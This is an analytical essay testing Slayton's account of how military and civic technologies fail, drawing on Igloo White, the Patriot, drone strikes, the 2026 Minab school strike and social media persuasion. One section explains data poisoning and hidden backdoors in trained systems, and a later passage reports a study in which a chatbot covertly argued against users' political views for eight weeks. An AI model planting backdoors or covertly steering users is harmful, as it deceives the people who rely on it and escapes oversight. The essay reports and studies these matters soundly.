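In *The War against Trucks*, the official Air Force historian Nalty (2005) describes a much less effective system. He quotes General Alton Slay, who ran operations for the Air Force command in Vietnam and doubted that anyone could prove "that we killed a single truck" by bombing convoys at night from sensor signals. That technique closely resembles the one Edwards describes. The most effective weapon against trucks was a slow gunship, which mostly found targets with its own sensors.

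The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks in four dry seasons. Few people outside the command believed this. Senate staff reported that most American officials, even Air Force officers, discounted the claims by about 30 percent, and that the claim for the latest year exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy thought existed in all of North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted the claims by 75 percent, which would leave 11,500 trucks. Air & Space Forces Magazine defends the claims by citing the Air Force historian Eduard Mark, who found that they roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported. That is hard to reconcile with Nalty's figures for the best season, 1970–71, when the Air Force claimed more than 19,000 trucks. North Vietnam had acquired fewer than 6,000 in each of the three years to 1970. Part of the gap may be trucks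 that were damaged, repaired and hit again.

Slayton calls the operation "a very expensive failure", and Nalty's history supports this judgment. Setting up the system cost a little over $2 billion, including laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft. Nalty puts the running costs at about $200 million a year in one place and at least $2 billion in total in another, but these figures are inconsistent for a system that ran about five years. He concludes that the campaign made the war costlier for North Vietnam without weakening its resolve. An Air Force intelligence chief at the time thought it had impeded perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the enemy's supplies.

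The two accounts differ more over deception. Slayton gives spoofing as one reason for the failure, citing empty trucks sent to create false signals and animals used to set off the urine sensors. Air & Space Forces Magazine confirms that the North Vietnamese drove animals up the trail, and adds that they hung buckets of urine in the trees. A North Vietnamese general said sensor drops were recognizable because the planes dived at a shallower angle and the objects seemed to fall more slowly. Soldiers could then find the sensors and destroy them, avoid them or, as Nalty suggests, play recorded truck noises near them. But Nalty treats such tricks as a minor factor and blames the failure mainly on jungle cover, North Vietnamese resilience, weak technology and American ignorance of the trail, which may have grown to 12,000 miles of roads and paths.

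The sensors could monitor only the roads that planners knew about. In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks, many of which had come down the trail unnoticed. When the Air Force's Pacific commander asked how his forces had missed them, the analyst C. V. Sturdevant answered that the sensors had worked, but that it had been a mistake to assume they covered enough of the road network. An intelligence officer told Congress that the sensors had picked up unusual traffic, but that nobody could tell from it that North Vietnam had switched from sending in small groups to a full invasion. Both explanations describe a model that was wrong or out of date, which is Slayton's first risk.

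This does not make her wrong about the second risk, because an enemy can exploit a model without faking anything. The North Vietnamese drove their convoys late in the afternoon, when American day patrols had gone home and the sky was still too bright for the gunships. Hiding roads and learning timetables were both deliberate, and they probably did more damage than the buckets of urine. They also blur the line between her two risks, because an enemy who keeps building new roads is changing the circumstances.

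The sensors did track North Vietnamese troops effectively during the siege of the Marine base at Khe Sanh in early 1968, and the Marines acknowledged this even though they had opposed the wider project. The defenders had to watch only the approaches to one base, a far smaller task than watching the whole trail.

### Brittle machines and better eyes

Slayton never names brittleness in her essay, but two of her fellow panelists, the engineer Missy Cummings and the military analyst Paul Scharre, wrote about it. In the roundtable that Horowitz and colleagues introduced, Scharre called current AI methods "powerful but brittle".

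In a 2018 experiment that Cummings gave as an example, a vision program recognized simulated images of a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire truck in ordinary positions. When the experimenters turned the vehicles to unusual angles, the program labeled them as things like a punching bag, a parachute or a bobsled. The missile-finding program that Lin describes failed in much the same way when its testers changed the viewing angle. The Patriot was brittle too, because although its error grew smoothly, it could follow a Scud after 19 hours of running but not after 21.

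Cummings doubted that machine vision was ready for the road, let alone for war. She wrote that no company had shown it could keep a car driving for long without a safety driver. That is no longer true, as Waymo now runs a paid driverless taxi service in several American cities. The company says its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The cars use radar and lasers as well as cameras, so vision software alone doesn't explain their performance. But the misread fire truck is now a badly outdated example of the state of the art. Crash rates are averages, though, and a car that is safer than people overall can still, in a rare situation, do something that hardly any person would do.

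Scharre expected AI to become reliable, and in some cases better than people, at tasks that armed forces can rehearse in peacetime, such as driving. He called adapting to an enemy's tactics "another matter entirely", because wars are rare and realistic data about them are scarce. Waymo's record supports his forecast about driving, but it provides little evidence about how AI would handle an enemy, because construction crews don't place cones to deceive its cars.

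### Decoys and poisoned data

Some of today's deception resembles what was used on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Cummings mentions Chinese balloons made to look like incoming missiles, so that a defender wastes interceptors on them. Russia has similarly sent unarmed drones along with armed ones in Ukraine. Other methods exploit how a trained system processes images. Horowitz and colleagues describe an MIT experiment that altered a model turtle so that a vision program reliably classified it as a rifle. People would not make that mistake, which is a reason to keep some human observers, though adding more of them helps little against a decoy that also fools people.

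In *data poisoning*, an attacker slips bad examples into the data from which a system learns, before the system is finished. North Vietnamese soldiers had to fool Igloo White's sensors again and again, but an attacker may need to poison the data only once. The poisoning can create a backdoor, a response that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it.

In 2020 Horowitz and colleagues pointed to two programs at the research agency of the American intelligence services. TrojAI aimed to build software that could detect when a system had been trained on poisoned data, and SAILS aimed to keep attackers from finding sensitive training data. The editors still thought the threat was widespread, especially as algorithms grew more complex and used more training data. They also warned that poisoning could make a brittle system worse. If so, operators may find it hard to tell an attack from an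 ordinary failure, because in both cases they see only a system that has started to make mistakes.

### What maintenance can and cannot fix

Slayton's remedy is continual maintenance, so that the models inside machines do not go out of date. The Patriot's history supports her, but it also shows that maintenance takes more than writing corrections. Somebody has to notice the problem first, and then take the system out of service to install the fix. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders declined to attach portable ones because they feared causing a shutdown. The Army learned about the clock problem only because the Israelis did attach them. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each time a battery had to shut down for at least an hour or two, leaving it unable to defend anything.

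The Defense Department's new rule that the latest commercial models should enter service within 30 days of release would help with part of this. Regular updates establish a routine and a route for getting corrections to the field, and the Patriot's correction spent most of its ten days waiting for transport. Newer models may also be less brittle. But the company that trains a commercial model does not know which decoys an enemy began using last week, or that one unit is using its equipment in a way nobody planned, so even the newest model can be out of date about the things that matter most in a particular war. Similarly, Igloo White's planners missed some roads, and better computers in Thailand would not have found them.

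Each update also brings risks. The Patriot's programmers had to change the software in about half a dozen places and missed some of them. Replacing a whole AI model is a far larger change, and the new training data give an attacker another opportunity. These risks are reasons to test every update under the conditions in which people will use it, not reasons to keep old software.

Sometimes the right response is to stop using a system where it fails. A commander may not be able to withdraw a system in the middle of a battle, but can still tell its operators what its limits are. In February 1991, the Army could have kept the Patriot's clock accurate without new software by telling crews to turn each battery off and on every few hours. This took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

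## When a system misdirects the people who use it

The Patriot and Igloo White failed largely because engineers and planners made wrong assumptions about the world. Slayton's other two risks, which she illustrates with drone operators and social media, come from designers' assumptions about users. An American strike on an Iranian school in February 2026 is a harder test of her argument than any case she could have used in 2020.

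### What Akrich meant by a script

The French sociologist Madeleine Akrich described the idea of a script in *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* (1992). Engineers have to guess who will use their product, what those people know and how much to trust them, and they build these guesses into the product. Slayton quotes Akrich's statement that technical objects "define a framework of action together with the actors and the space" for that action.

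One of Akrich's examples is a solar lighting kit that French engineers designed for poorer countries. They expected users to tamper with it, so they gave it fixed-length wires and nonstandard plugs, which made the kit hard to fit into people's rooms. A control box cut the power before the battery ran too low, sometimes while people were watching television in the evening. One electrician grew so tired of the complaints that he wired a bypass around the box. Akrich looks for scripts in cases like this, where real users differ from the ones the engineers imagined.

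In Slayton's view, the idea changes where to look for the cause of an accident. When a drone crew misreads a video and kills the wrong people, she thinks it is too simple to blame "operator error" and recommend more training, because commanders and designers gave the crew a job that nobody could do reliably. If she is right, a replacement crew would make similar mistakes.

### What drone crews have to judge

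Slayton writes that drone operators work from grainy video, electronic signals and assumptions about what suspicious behavior looks like. They must identify and kill people who pose a threat while keeping civilian deaths low. Video can show men carrying guns, but not whether men in that district usually bring guns to weddings. Slayton says, without giving places or dates, that operators have mistaken armed wedding guests for men planning an attack, and families praying at dawn for jihadists.

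The wedding is probably the one near Rada, in Yemen, where American missiles hit a procession of vehicles on December 12, 2013. Human Rights Watch, in *A Wedding That Became a Funeral* (2014), counted at least 12 dead and concluded that some or all of them may have been civilians. The case doesn't fit Slayton's description perfectly. American officials said anonymously that they were targeting a particular member of al-Qaeda, who escaped, and that the dead were militants. If so, any mistake was about who was in the vehicles rather than why the men had guns.

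The detail about the prayers matches a strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on February 21, 2010, which Cloud (2011) reconstructed in *Anatomy of an Afghan War Tragedy*. A drone crew in Nevada followed three vehicles for hours and took the passengers' dawn prayers as a sign that they were Taliban. Helicopters then attacked the convoy. The Americans counted 15 or 16 dead, while Afghan elders counted 23, including two small boys.

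The Army's investigator blamed the operators in that case. He found that the crew had played down signs that the travelers were not an attacking force, and analysts in Florida, watching the same video, had reported seeing children. This difference in judgment weakens the claim that the script was at fault. But the crew's job was to protect American soldiers a few miles from the convoy, and people whose task is to find threats tend to see them. Both explanations seem partly right, because a better crew might have stopped this attack but could not have made such judgments safe in general.

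### Does distance make strikes more careful?

Slayton says little about the possibility that remote operation saves civilians. A crew in Nevada is in no danger and can keep watching, while people under threat may have to decide in minutes. Distance would have helped the crew of the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel on a ship within range of enemy aircraft.

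The American government's own figures suggest that drone strikes kill few civilians. In 2016, the Director of National Intelligence reported that 473 counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones, most of them by drones, had killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians over seven years. Civilians made up roughly 2 to 5 percent of the dead. But the government decided who counted as a combatant, and private groups' estimates of civilian deaths ranged from about 200 to more than 900.

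Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the American military, made a fairer comparison in *Drone Strikes* (2013), between drones and crewed aircraft in the same war, in Afghanistan. He found that a drone strike was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by a crewed aircraft. The data are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether drones flew harder missions. Lewis recommended better training, which implies that he did not think distance made the mistakes inevitable.

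Being able to watch for longer is an advantage, but the Uruzgan crew used the extra time to confirm what they already believed.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A preliminary American military inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible, and a United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States. The mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor reports 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

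The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Between 2013 and 2016, Iranians fenced it off from the base, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink, according to *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly took the strike coordinates from that record.

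An American analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff looked at the building several times, but nobody corrected the record.

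Three sources told CNN that senior officers also ignored more direct warnings from the software for developing targets, which called for staff to verify old intelligence again before using it, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. Leaders in Washington kept pressing junior officers for targets, so analysts first updated the records of missile launchers, aircraft and other urgent threats, according to 袁 (2026), a Chinese summary of CNN's reporting titled *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. It adds that many lower-priority records, some of them ten years old, had not been updated when the war began.

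At least one other safeguard was missing. According to EconoTimes' summary of a Bloomberg investigation, specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and the investigation connects their absence to staff cuts. Commanders can also have the intelligence behind a target vetted separately, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab.

### How far was Maven to blame?

Critics suspected AI within days because Central Command was using the Maven Smart System to plan its strikes. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into a single picture. Commanders can use it to sort and rank targets, choose a unit and weapon, and order the attack from the same screen. The system included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Reports differ on how much Claude did.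 The Decoder credits it with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) says it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

Early evidence suggested that the software was not to blame. In March officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and spoke of "human error in wartime" (quoted in Klare). A week later Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the bombing. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas a fixed site like the base would have come from a target list that people had compiled over decades. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software that compares satellite images could have found the new walls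 and entrance. Even an internet search could have found the school.

In September, officials involved in the Defense Department's internal review gave Bloomberg an account with a different emphasis, saying that Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day and that some people at Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. Some had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to CCTV's Chinese summary, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

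These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People created the false record and failed to correct it, as Albergotti's sources said. Maven could then have included the record in a ranked list, where it would have looked like the result of a fresh analysis. Months earlier, Just Security had warned that such software could give an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". Researchers use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. Central Command staff may have made a more specific error by relying on Maven for a check that its maker says it was never meant to perform.

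All of this comes from anonymous sources. When O'Connor's article appeared on November 26, the department had still not published its findings, although lawmakers say an initial report reached Central Command in April. Until the department publishes them, the claim that people relied too much on Maven is plausible but unproven, and nobody can say how much difference that reliance made.

### An outdated model or a bad script?

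The record of the school was an outdated model in Slayton's sense, much like the assumption built into the Patriot that a battery would run for only a few hours. But the record does not fully explain the strike. The Army did not know how long a Patriot could safely run, whereas in Minab's case the databases contained warnings that old records needed checking. The outdated record led to the strike because of how people were working, so the script was part of the cause.

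It is harder to say what was wrong with that script. The written procedure was sound in at least one respect, because it required someone to check old records. Commanders bypassed it, much as Akrich's electrician bypassed the control box. One could therefore argue that the design was good and people disobeyed it, which is close to the explanation Slayton rejects. Her best reply is that the script included the working conditions as well as the warnings. Leaders demanded targets quickly, and Maven could help produce them in minutes, but checking a record by hand was no faster than before. Officers would predictably skip the slow step under those conditions.

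That reply is persuasive, but it stretches the idea of a script. If a script includes the software, the deadline and the demands of superiors, we can blame almost any bad decision on one, and the idea explains little. It is more useful to ask which part of the arrangement somebody could have changed. Designers could have kept Maven from listing a target whose record nobody had checked recently. The 2019 note could have reached commanders if the two systems had been connected. Neither change would have needed better AI or more careful operators.

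A bad script also doesn't excuse everyone who works within it. Just Security thought a war crimes prosecution unlikely because nobody seemed to have known that the building was a school, and considered a charge of dereliction of duty more realistic. The UN mission disagreed and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Just Security also thought it would be hard to hold commanders responsible without evidence that someone had warned them. CNN's sources later described warnings, though about old records in general, not this school. If those sources are right, then under Slayton's argument the blame moves from whoever prepared the coordinates to the senior officers who chose speed over checking.

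The strike could have happened without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. But AI allows a military to carry out more strikes. If one target record in a thousand were as wrong as Minab's, a campaign of 500 strikes would probably include no such mistake, while a campaign of 13,000 would include about 13. The rate is invented, but the arithmetic shows why a military that speeds up its targeting needs to do more checking than before.

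### Counting targets

The war in Iran offers some support for Slayton's claim that a narrow script can undermine a wider strategy. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, and that the Defense Department's chief AI officer presented that number as an achievement in September. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz remained effectively blockaded.

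Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems help the military find as many valuable targets as possible, but do not show whether hitting more of them faster leads to victory. He thinks leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Sources O'Connor cites say the head of Central Command had told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted.

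Central Command's view is more favorable. Its commander says the campaign achieved its objectives in less than 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Faster threat warnings also protected American aircrews. A general credited AI with cutting the time these warnings took to reach the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Slayton's account of narrow tasks barely allows for such a large benefit.

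AI also probably did not cause the confusion Feldstein describes. O'Connor notes that American commanders complained of running out of targets in Korea and Afghanistan too, long before Maven. The Air Force also measured a war by what was easy to count when it counted trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Maven probably makes this habit more tempting, because the count rises so quickly.

Lewis, who had compared drones with crewed aircraft, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. Cohen reports that analysts normally review all the relevant intelligence after a notable strike, but by early July nobody had ordered that review for Minab. An official told him that the separate inquiry had replaced it. Other sources said the department was doing damage control, a year after a similar review had contradicted President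 Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. The head of the agency that wrote that earlier review later lost his job. Lewis also said that armed forces rarely ask for features that help prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

### Habits, bots and chatbots

The last risk Slayton describes concerns citizens more than soldiers. Social media platforms reduce much of what people do to liking, following and tagging. She argues that this makes it easy for bots, automated accounts that pose as people, to blend in. It also encourages users to react without thinking, and she believes these machine-like habits make them easier to manipulate.

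Good evidence supports Slayton's point about habits. In *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) showed Facebook users true and false headlines and asked which they would share. The 15 percent with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 37 percent of the false headlines shared. People who were rewarded for sharing accurate headlines kept sharing them after the rewards stopped. This supports Slayton because it suggests that a platform's design shapes habits and that a different design could improve them.

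The evidence that outsiders can use these habits to change people's politics is much weaker. Eady and colleagues (2023) tracked the beliefs of about 1,500 American Twitter users before and after the 2016 election and estimated how many posts from Russian influence accounts each could have seen. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and most of them were committed Republicans, whose views the posts were unlikely to shift further. Many of the accounts were run by trolls, people paid to pose as ordinary users, so the study tests the effect of bots only indirectly. It also could not measure subtler harm, such as making a fringe opinion look popular.

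Chatbots allow a more direct test of hidden influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

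This counts against the idea that covert influence builds up easily through daily use, but not directly against the mechanism Slayton describes, in which people click by reflex. Someone can share a false story by reflex without changing their mind about anything. The covert chatbot also could argue its case only when its topic came up, so some users may have rarely seen its arguments.

The result is more troubling for Slayton's remedy, which is "more deliberative and reflective modes of human-machine interaction". A conversation about the reasons for a policy is more deliberative than a click, but in this experiment AI had the larger effect in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasion by open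 argument is different from manipulation, and some of those people may have changed their minds for good reasons. But AI can also argue well for a bad policy, and slowing down to listen to it would then make things worse.
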